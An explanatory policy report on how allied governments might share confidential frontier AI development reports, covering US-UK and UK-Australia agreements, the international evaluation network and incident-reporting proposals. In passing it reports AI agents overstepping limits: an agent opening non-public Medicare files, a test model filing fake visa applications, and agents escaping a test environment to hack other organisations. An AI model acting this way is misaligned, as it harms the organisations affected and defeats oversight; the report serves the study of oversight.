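# Sharing frontier AI development reports with allied governments

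## What are frontier AI development reports, and why do allied governments want them?

A frontier AI development report is a non-public document in which a developer tells a government how it builds its most capable ("frontier") models and uses them internally. Only a handful of companies can afford to train such models. The report covers test results, incidents in which a system went beyond its limits, and the share of the company's research that AI now does. Governments receive this information in pieces and under various names, sometimes because a law requires it and sometimes because a company volunteers it.

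The first recipient of a report is the government body to which the developer first gives it. Onward sharing begins when that body passes the report, or its contents, to another government. Most public evidence of allied cooperation on AI concerns governments letting each other's experts test models and exchanging the results. That evidence is useful, but it does not show that any government has shared a confidential report with another.

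The subject has become pressing because AI companies increasingly use their own systems to build the next ones. The *Technical primer* published on 30 November 2026 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, calls this AI R&D automation. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments, while people still set priorities and judge results. More capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. AISI is uncertain how fast and how far this loop will go, but worries that faster progress could outpace the work of measuring capabilities and developing safeguards.

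The US government has asked for this kind of information before. In January 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring some developers to report safety test results before release, under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) described this as the first formal programme of its kind. The department later proposed a standing rule that would have covered development activities, cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model), according to TechTarget's *U.S. begins rulemaking for AI developers on riskiest models*. *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, noted that by October 2026 federal policy rested mainly on voluntary pledges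 and executive orders, and Congress had passed no AI law.

### How a report differs from model access and from a system card

Model access means that a government body tests the model itself. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, directs a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, criticised the White House for keeping that framework secret. Such testing can show what a model can do, but it reveals little about how the company made the model, how many of its researchers' tasks AI has taken over, or what has happened inside the company recently.

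A system card is a public document that a developer issues alongside a new model and that includes a summary of the model's evaluations. Competitors and attackers read it too, so the developer leaves out whatever would help them. By the time the card is published, the company may also have been using the model internally for some time.

A study of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an idea of what public documents leave out. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks with confidential research, staff interviews and performance data on unreleased models. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, METR concluded that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure it called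 uncertain. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), an essay by an employee of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, refers to Anthropic's "aggressive redactions" in the public version and to critics who thought the published evidence lacked rigour partly because of them. METR's study is not a development report, since METR is not a government, but such a report would contain material similar to what METR saw and the public did not.

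### Who receives such reports today

State laws impose some reporting duties. California's SB 53 provides for developers to give the state summaries of risk from internal use of their models, which are closer to development reports than published documents alone would be. New York will become a second state recipient when its RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Disclosure law determines what either state may pass on. Neither law provides a clear view of automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that the transparency mandates enacted by then did not focus on indicators of progress in automating AI R&D. Public knowledge of that progress depended almost wholly on what CSET called "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

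At the federal level, the natural first recipient is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* reported in May 2026 that CAISI reviews models under voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. AISI has also received early access to models from American developers. Both arrangements are voluntary, and the public evidence on both is about testing. A developer may well explain a good deal in confidence during testing, but agreeing to testing does not by itself oblige it to report on its research.

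The newest demand comes from the White House. On 4 October 2026, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 9 October, the Force declared that developers must report security incidents involving their models, in response to Anthropic's disclosure that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The Force described notification and repair as a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but specified no penalty and no way to check compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

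Its legal footing is therefore doubtful. Eight days later, Clayton still described mandatory reporting as something the Force was considering (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). The Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, would build the reporting system, which should warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards). Even when complete, such a system would collect only incident notices, which are a small part of a development report.

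Several proposed bills would give this reporting a statutory basis. Anthropic's draft would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department and outside evaluators to report an imminent risk of the gravest kinds within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act, as De Mooy describes it, would require Commerce to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. That duty to share information extends only to another part of the US government.

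### The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, has made the proposal closest to a full development report. DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (26 October 2026) reported that an ARI framework would give the US government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. ARI's earlier blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), sets out such a disclosure requirement in some detail.

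The August blueprint would apply to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the arithmetic operations used in training) and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The developer would file a confidential report on the automation of its research every quarter, and would also file within four business days of discovering a material change. ARI modeled these requirements on the reports that listed companies send to the US securities regulator.

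The filings would mainly report quantities that an outsider can audit, above all the share of computing power used for autonomous work in each category of research. Developers' own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that AI replaces, would only supplement these figures. Each filing would also describe human review, including the proportion of autonomous outputs that a person examines. ARI wants to know whether supervisors can still intervene before an AI system's work enters the wider research process, and whether they have time to assess that work given its volume and speed.

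The August blueprint names no foreign government as a recipient. Developers would file reports with a federal regulator, under security controls and exemptions from freedom-of-information law. An accredited private examiner could see a developer's underlying records if the regulator ordered an inspection. Allied governments would get the same as the public, which is summaries in one category only (safety, evaluation and oversight) and an annual aggregate report. The blueprint neither forbids nor explicitly allows the regulator to brief allies such as the British or Australian government on the filings.

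### What is in a report, and how sensitive it is

Whether an ally should see part of a report depends a good deal on what that part contains. The table below lists the contents from least to most sensitive. The ranking is based on reasoning about how others could use the material, not on a record of actual leaks.

| Content | What an ally could do with it | What a leak would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Find and repair affected systems, preserve logs, warn other operators | Embarrassment and legal exposure for the developer; a guide for attackers if the weakness is still open |
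| Test results | Prepare defences before release and compare the results with its own tests | Attackers learn which models and which lines of attack are worth their effort |
| Measures of AI's share in research | Judge how soon new capabilities may arrive and plan staff and safeguards accordingly | Competitors and investors learn the company's pace; rival states may speed up in response |
| Research methods | Check whether the developer's claims about progress and human control hold up | Competitors or hostile states can copy advances that cost the developer years and large sums |
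| Model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) | Run and study the model without the developer | A thief has the model itself, can strip out its safeguards, and cannot be made to give it back |

Weights do not belong in a development report, because handing them over would be an extreme form of model access. The table includes them because they mark the upper end of the scale and because a report may have to mention them. For example, PYMNTS reported that one bill before Congress would require companies to disclose unauthorised access to weights.

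The upper rows contain most of what an ally needs urgently. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, argues for getting test results quickly to those who can act on them. Governments could work with private companies to use a new capability for defense, or tighten export controls, but they need lead time to coordinate. Neither step requires a description of the training method behind the capability. A first recipient could therefore pass on an incident notice or a test finding and withhold the rest.

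The middle row is harder because an ally learns little from a bare figure for AI's share in research unless the method behind it is sound, and CSET judges the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated research. The figure alone seems easy to share, since a competitor could copy little from it. But an ally that wanted to check it would have to ask for the underlying data, which is closer to the research methods lower in the table.

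### Why allies ask

All five companies with CAISI agreements are American, so an allied government that wants to know what frontier AI systems are coming must learn it from a foreign company or that company's government. These systems can affect the ally even though they are built abroad. An AI agent running in an American data centre can get into an allied ministry's website as easily as an American one, and a model that makes cyberattacks cheaper does so for attackers everywhere.

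Allies can already read system cards, and AISI can test models before release, but those tests come late in development. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to evidence that a model in internal use can reach dangerous capability levels before any public release, and the company decides when outsiders first see it. Figures on how fast research is accelerating would give an ally earlier warning than a test of the finished model, if the figures are reliable.

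Access can also stop at short notice. In 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers not to share new models with AISI before release. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed that request, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The episode concerned access to models rather than reports, but it shows how much the British government's knowledge of American models depends on decisions in Washington. A government in that position has reason to want a second source of information.

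There is a respectable argument that allies want too much. *Iron Makes Iron* accepts that humans must keep practical control over AI development, but it calls the debate about self-improving AI unfocused and oversimplified, and raises concern about policies that treat the use of AI in AI research as a kind of illness. It was written by an employee of a company that would have to file the reports, which is a reason to read it with some care but not to dismiss it. Its objection is more about what governments might do with the figures than about whether they should have them. The objection is weaker against incident notices, because the ally may be the one harmed by the incident.

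In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States had proposed a notification mechanism with China for AI incidents that affect national security, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The mechanism would cover incidents, not whole reports. But if the United States is willing to consider such a channel with a rival, having one with an ally such as Australia is not a radical idea.

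### The Medicare case

Australia had reason to want a frontier AI development report. In the Medicare case, named after the country's public health insurance scheme, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August and told Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files.

OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover what its agent had done, depending on which day in August it made the discovery, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia. Detection took longer than notification whichever day it was.

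A reporting duty can shorten only the second part, because the deadline is counted from when the company finds out. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a four-business-day limit for reporting changes in research automation. If that limit had applied to OpenAI and had also covered incidents, notice would have been due between 6 August and 4 September, about five weeks sooner at best and six days sooner at worst. The notice would have gone to a US regulator, so Australia would have benefited only if the regulator passed it on.

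The Super Intelligence Force's demand came a month too late for this case, but its terms might have helped because they cover the injured party as well as the government. *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, an account by the Polish broadcaster RMF24, reports that companies must give notice at once and cooperate with the institutions they have harmed. It also mentions cooperation with federal and state law enforcement, which suggests that the Force had American victims in mind. A rule requiring the developer to notify the affected body, wherever it is, would have been the most direct way to inform Canberra and would have involved no onward sharing.

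It is unclear from the dates alone whether any US body knew before 10 September. If CAISI or another agency heard in August, Australia waited because information held by the US did not reach it, and a channel between the two governments would have helped. If no US agency knew, there would have been nothing to share through such a channel, and the remedy would have to begin with a duty on OpenAI to report.

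Neither remedy addresses the weeks before OpenAI noticed, and Anthropic had a delay too. Its test model submitted its first visa application in May, but RMF24 reports that the company detected its incidents only in late September. A regular development report could help with this delay in a way that an incident notice can't. If a developer had to state each quarter what proportion of its agents' actions a person or a monitoring system reviews, a government could see how much went unreviewed before an incident occurred. An ally with that figure could at least have searched its own logs without waiting for the developer to notify it.

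## What does the 2024 US–UK memorandum let the two institutes share?

On 1 April 2024, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. It set up a partnership between the UK's AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI the following year. The two institutes intend to share information "across the breadth of their activities", subject to law and contracts. That wording is broad enough to cover a development report if either institute held one. Nearly all the public evidence of the partnership's work concerns model access and test results, not reports.

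### The published terms

Neither government appears to have published the memorandum itself. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) is a short public note that summarises its "key elements". UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024) records that Donelan listed the same five activities for MPs two weeks later and added no terms. The full text may well contain more, such as rules on confidentiality, so any reading of the summary is provisional.

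The summary begins with a shared approach to model evaluations, including their methods, infrastructure and processes. A test score depends a good deal on how the test is run. A model that may use a hundred million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) on a simulated cyberattack will usually get further than one limited to ten million. If both institutes test in the same way, a British official can interpret an American result. That would also help officials interpret the test results in a development report.

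The institutes then agree to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. This is a modest aim, since anyone can use such a model and the testers need no confidential information from its developer. Between October and November 2024 they ran such a test with Singapore's institute on Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. According to NIST, the testers mainly wanted to learn how to test together, so they used three public benchmarks even though they knew some were probably too easy to yield new findings. They ran the test as members of the Network, the wider group of national institutes, so it is hard to tell how much the bilateral memorandum contributed.

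The institutes promise only to "explore" two of the remaining activities, joint technical research and staff exchanges. A British official on secondment in Washington might see a good deal of confidential material, but the host's secrecy rules would still limit what that person could lawfully share with the UK.

The last activity is sharing information. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* was a little more specific about this than the British note. The institutes would share "vital information about the capabilities and risks" of AI models and systems, as well as fundamental safety research. A development report would contain that sort of information, but so would test results, and in April 2024 the institutes were mainly setting out to build tests.

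### "In accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts"

The institutes "intend to" share information under the memorandum, so neither has a right to receive anything. If AISI asked for a development report and CAISI declined, CAISI would not be in breach. The unpublished text could contain firmer commitments, but that would be unusual. Two comparable agreements that are public in full, a 2025 US–UK technology deal and a 2026 memorandum between Australia and Canada, expressly disclaim any legally binding obligation.

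The memorandum also does not override secrecy law. Officials who must keep a company's information confidential can disclose it only through a legal gateway, meaning a provision of law that permits the disclosure, and a memorandum of understanding cannot create one.

The word "contracts" matters most to developers because the memorandum leaves in force any promises of confidentiality in the institutes' agreements with companies. The institutes learn much of what they know under such agreements, including those described in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

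Suppose that OpenAI gave CAISI a development report under a contract that restricted it to CAISI's staff, and that AISI then asked for a copy. CAISI could refuse. If it wanted to help, it would first have to establish that US law allowed the disclosure, then get a confidentiality waiver from OpenAI, which is the company's written permission to discuss the report with AISI. The memorandum provides neither permission, but it does give CAISI's officials a useful contact at AISI and some assurance that both governments favour the exchange.

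The condition might frustrate British officials, but it probably helps make the partnership possible, because a company would share less with one government if it expected its confidential information to pass automatically to another.

### What passed between the institutes in 2024

The clearest documented transfer came in June 2024. According to Anthropic, as reported in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024), the UK's AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and then passed its results to the US institute. This is the closest case on record to onward sharing under the partnership, since one government gave another confidential findings about a company's unreleased model.

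Unlike a development report, however, the findings came from AISI's own testing, not from a document that Anthropic had written about its research. Anthropic also publicised the transfer, which suggests that it had no objection. And the findings went from London to Washington, whereas most of what allies want to know would have to go the other way.

The findings may also have been fairly limited. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred from Anthropic's model card (a short technical document on the model) that AISI had only shallow access, on the assumption that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. That is a guess based on an omission, but an institute can share only what the developer let it find out.

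Later that year both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* called the evaluation joint, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests". The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and safety. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described each team's methods separately. The US team, for example, used a language model to grade whether Claude's safeguards held. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them in November.

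The two institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. NIST published an overview, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and the accompanying technical report covered biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. For the last of these, the British team had o1 work as an agent on programming and AI development tasks.

This part of the o1 test comes closest to what a development report would cover. A government can learn something about whether AI can speed up AI research by watching a model attempt the work. But like any test of a model, it could not show how much of OpenAI's own research the model was already doing.

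In both joint tests, each institute dealt with the developer and did its own testing, so neither depended on the other for information about the model. In its later security work, AISI also got sensitive details directly from the companies. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI thanked Anthropic and OpenAI, which were also working with CAISI, for in-depth access that included non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. If a developer wanted Britain to have its development report, sending a second copy to AISI would be simpler than asking CAISI to forward one.

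### Cooperation since the US institute became CAISI

The partnership continued after the US institute changed its name. In September 2025 the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing, with one clause on the institutes. The White House announced in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" their work together. The deal's text, published by the White House as *Memorandum of Understanding*, gives them a shared mission "to promote secure AI innovation". They are to work on best practice in measurement and standards, improve understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities, and exchange staff.

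The clause doesn't mention exchanging information about particular companies or models. On paper, Britain loses nothing by this, because the deal leaves existing agreements between the two countries unchanged, presumably including the 2024 wording on information sharing. But the omission suggests that the Trump administration thought of the partnership mainly as a project on measurement and standards.

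The United States suspended the deal in December 2025 over trade. The deal was to take effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider economic agreement. American officials had grown frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) also reported that the Americans wanted concessions outside technology. When AI cooperation depends on a trade agreement, a dispute over food rules can delay it.

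The institutes kept working together all the same. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results. In one set of tasks, the model had to exploit 41 known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) in this field. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

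The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent these attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a success there is weaker evidence of how the model would do against a real company's defences.

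Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July, a week after the release. An ally would want similar speed from any channel for urgent findings. But this was an easy case, because the model was already public and neither government had to protect information that Moonshot had shared in confidence.

When the White House asked developers in 2026 to withhold new American models from AISI, the memorandum gave Britain no right to see them. By October AISI was testing the latest of them, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cautioned that Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" while it relied on someone else's technology (Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs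 a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill.

*UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV, 2026), an Associated Press story of 30 November 2026, put the budget of the American institute, CAISI, at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. (It also called the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so CAISI may have changed its name again.) CAISI is closer to the developers and likelier to receive their reports first, but it has far less money to analyse them. That gives Washington a practical reason to want British help, which may be AISI's best argument for being shown a report.

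### How the UK–Australia memorandum compares

Britain signed a similar memorandum with Australia in Canberra on 25 May 2026. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the two countries' institutes would "share information on frontier AI capabilities", along with research findings and best practice in evaluation. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) refers to information and expertise on emerging capabilities and risks. Both documents are summaries, and the memorandum itself does not seem to be public.

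The Australian overview names frontier capabilities more directly than the 2024 British summary did, but it adds little, because sharing "across the breadth of their activities" already covered capabilities and the US Commerce Department had mentioned them explicitly. The overview also describes an institute that was still being set up, so only one partner had testing experience when the partnership began.

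The more important difference is that neither Britain nor Australia is home to the companies with CAISI agreements. AISI can give Australia its own research and methods, and probably its own test results where its agreements with developers allow. But Britain would get any confidential account of how Anthropic or OpenAI conducts its research from an American company or agency, under whatever conditions that source imposed. AISI would have to satisfy those conditions before sharing the account with Australia.

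Ministers signed this memorandum 24 days before an OpenAI agent opened the Medicare files, yet Australia learned of the incident only when OpenAI told it in September. There is no public sign that AISI knew any earlier, and Britain could not share information it did not have, so the delay does not show that the memorandum failed.

The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) gives the best idea of the terms that institutes accept when they write them out in full. Britain and the United States are not parties to it, and their own memoranda may differ.

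| Agreement | Public text | What the institutes mean to share | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK memorandum, April 2024 | Summary | Information across the breadth of their activities | National laws, regulations and contracts |
| US–UK technology deal, September 2025 | Full | Best practice in measurement and standards, understanding of advanced capabilities, staff | National law and international obligations; not binding |
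| Australia–Canada memorandum, March 2026 | Full | Information on AI technologies, risks, methods, tools and evaluations | No security-classified material; domestic law; confidentiality; not binding |
| UK–Australia memorandum, May 2026 | Summary | Information on emerging capabilities and risks, testing practice, research | None in the summaries |

Two of the Australia–Canada terms would cause difficulty for a development report. First, the memorandum does not authorise sharing material that either government has classified. If the US government classified a developer's report, as it might if the report described an unfixed weakness or a dangerous capability, the US could not share it under an agreement like this.

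The other is the rule on passing information further. Each side is expected to keep what it receives confidential, but if it decides to disclose something, it need only "seek to provide reasonable notice" to the side that supplied it and tell the new recipient that the material is confidential. This is much weaker than originator control, under which the supplier decides who else may see the information. A developer would have good reason to refuse to let its research methods be shared on those terms. The two countries could write stricter rules into a separate implementing arrangement, which the memorandum allows.

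### Could a development report go this way?

The 2024 memorandum could serve as a channel for sharing development reports because its scope is broad. The summary does not limit sharing to test results. If CAISI received development reports as part of its work, those reports would fall within "the breadth of their activities", and the institutes could discuss them without a new agreement. The two institutes have also handled unreleased models together for several years.

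No development report, or substantial part of one, is publicly known to have passed between the two institutes. The known exchanges are the British test results of June 2024, the parallel tests later that year and joint work such as the assessment of Kimi K3. The absence of a known case is weak evidence that no report has ever been shared, because governments have little reason to announce the exchange of a confidential document, and the developer might insist that they don't. Still, the claim that the memorandum works as a channel for these reports remains untested in public.

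The memorandum links two institutes, but some of the newest American reporting demands come from other bodies. CAISI could share the incident notices that go to the Super Intelligence Force, or the summaries that California receives under SB 53, only if the body that held them passed them on first. The Force's head is also the director of national intelligence, who has other ways of reaching his British counterparts. The UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (October 2026) provides for "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", which suggests that the two governments did not expect ordinary exchanges between institutes to cover everything.

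## What do the multilateral networks share?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their institutes compare methods of testing AI models and publish findings from joint tests. No member is publicly known to have used the Network to pass on a developer's confidential report. In autumn 2026, other groups of governments called for sharing warnings about AI incidents, which would cover one part of a development report. These governments have agreed on the aim but not yet on a procedure.

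### How the Network came to focus on measurement

The Network grew out of a statement of intent on AI safety science from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 May 2024. It first met that November, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its early work went a little beyond testing. For its directors' 2025 meeting in Vancouver, it published a research agenda, led by Australia and Canada, on managing the risks of AI-generated content, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025).

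The members changed the Network's name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described this as a decision to concentrate on the science of measurement and evaluation. Adam Beaumont, then AISI's interim director, said the focus would be on helping partners develop rigorous and practical tests. The members had exchanged evaluation methods from the start, so the change was partly one of emphasis, but it also moved the Network further from handling information about particular companies.

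Britain also became the Network's coordinator, and its job is to help shape a common approach to measurement. The announcement does not give it the right to collect reports that other members hold.

### What the joint tests produced

The Network's first joint test was of Llama 3.1 405B, and by 2025 it had moved on to a third exercise, on AI agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and the leakage of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. Australia contributed to both. The institutes mainly wanted to improve how they test agents, and Singapore and the UK published the findings.

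Institutes that test the same model may have different aims. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that a tester may want to know how well a model can perform with every aid the tester can devise, or how well it performs in ordinary use. If Japan measured the first and Canada the second, their results could both be correct but would not be comparable.

The Network's main product is its first guide to best practice, which contains no company secrets. The Network completed it in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide is for third-party evaluators and covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full capability and keep suitable logs.

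Members have considered what to withhold. In an essay that accompanied the guide, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argued for maximum transparency about why and how an evaluator tests a model, but "selective disclosure" of dangerous details. The evaluator would withhold test data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, as well as what it learned about defeating safeguards. This is sensible advice for publications, but it doesn't settle how one government should share those details with another.

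### Why the Network is a poor channel for sensitive reports

The British and Australian accounts of the Network describe no rules for handling confidential material. Its founding documents may contain some, or the members may have agreed on some privately. But the Network has had little need of such rules, because it works on shared methods and publishes its joint findings.

A developer would worry about the size of the group. If, for illustration, each of the nine members other than the supplier independently had a 2% chance of leaking a report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 17%. In practice some members would be much more secure than others, and the supplier would have to worry most about the least secure.

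The exercise on agents shows how many organisations can be involved. Australia's technical contributions came from Data61 (part of its national research agency), the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and an AI institute at the University of New South Wales. Outside experts help in testing agents, but if the material were OpenAI's research methods, OpenAI would want to know who could read it at each of the four organisations.

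Members also have different rules on official secrecy and freedom of information, so a document that is exempt from public requests in one country may be open to them in another. The European Commission both represents the EU in the Network and enforces EU law on AI developers, so a report that a company volunteered to the US government could reach one of the company's regulators. The company would also want to know whether the Commission would share the report with the EU's 27 member states.

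Only four of the ten members (Australia, Canada, the UK and the US) belong to Five Eyes. The other six may still have security arrangements with particular allies. In June 2026 Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a General Security of Information Agreement with France, a type of agreement that governments use to protect classified information they exchange (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). He mentioned AI among the fields in which Canadian and French businesses were working together more, according to CFJC Today's *Carney announces new intelligence exchange agreement with France* (2026).

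Canada and France had already been in the Network together since 2024. Their agreement covers much more than AI, so it was not a judgment of the Network. But it suggests that governments protect shared secrets through bilateral agreements rather than by joining a technical group.

### What common methods could add

There is a good case that the Network helps with development reports even if none are shared through it. Suppose a developer reports that its latest model completed 60% of a set of research tasks. An ally would need to know how many attempts the model had, how much computing power it could use and who judged the results. If the report followed a format that both governments knew, officials could find the answers in it. Otherwise they would have to ask the developer, and each question would be another request for confidential information.

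The members have made some progress towards such a format. After San Diego they agreed that evaluators should report each evaluation separately, explain their choices, state how uncertain the results are and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They also agreed that report templates help, but left open how flexible the templates should be and what information evaluators should share.

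These methods would help most with the test results in a development report. They would help less with the figures for AI's share of the developer's research, which don't come from testing a model. Even an ally that fully understood the Network's guide could misread those figures. Writing a similar guide for them would be a useful project for the Network because it would require no confidential data.

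### Three plans for sharing incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Anthropic, Meta and Google soon reported that their own systems had hacked other organisations. Governments responded that autumn with three initiatives, all of which cover incidents rather than full development reports.

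| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (21 September) | Singapore's reporting pilot (28 October) | Paris Call (9 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supports it | At launch, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Singapore's prime minister proposed it and named no participants | Six governments on the French list, ten companies and four civil-society groups |
| What they would share | Reports of serious safety incidents | Incidents and near misses, sorted into common categories | Serious cyber and control incidents, and early signs of serious harm |
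| With whom | Not specified beyond governments and regional organisations | Like-minded countries and other parties that join | Companies with governments, governments with each other, companies with each other |
| Is it binding? | No | No | No |

#### The Call for Control

Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text on the Finnish president's website has 22 signatures, two of them Finnish. The leaders ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents".

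That phrase is all the Call contains on the subject. It doesn't define a serious incident, set a deadline or name anyone to receive the reports. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the Call is not binding and creates no new agency. The United States, China, Britain and France were absent from the launch. Five of the Network's ten members signed: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the Commission. By 28 October, leaders of 11 more countries, including France, had endorsed the Call. The absence of the United States matters most because American agencies are the most likely first recipients of reports on American models.

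The leaders also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. If the institution waited for public documents, it could convene governments too late. To act while a model was still in internal use, it would need something like a development report, and the Call does not specify how it would get one.

#### Singapore's pilot

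Stubb and Støre hosted an online meeting on 28 October with 22 countries and the European Commission. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested at the meeting that interested countries begin with a small pilot. They would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*.

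Wong noted that information about the safety of frontier models now comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also see failures. He wanted the pilot to include near misses, which may not trigger any existing duty to report. Reports from governments that use the models would avoid much of the difficulty with onward sharing. If an AI agent misbehaved on an Australian ministry's network, the ministry would have its own logs and could usually describe them to Singapore without asking the developer. The pilot could not reveal what happens inside a developer's laboratory, because no outside user sees it.

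He compared the idea to aviation, where the industry studies accidents and near misses so that everyone can learn from them. The comparison is fair about learning, but AI incidents need more secrecy. Explaining how an agent got past a safeguard can help an attacker do the same until the developer fixes it, while explaining why an engine failed rarely helps anyone bring down another aircraft. Wong's insistence on secure exchange is therefore important, but he left the pilot's participants to work out how to do it.

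#### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) records their agreement that "tangible and immediate results" are urgent in several areas, including incident reporting.

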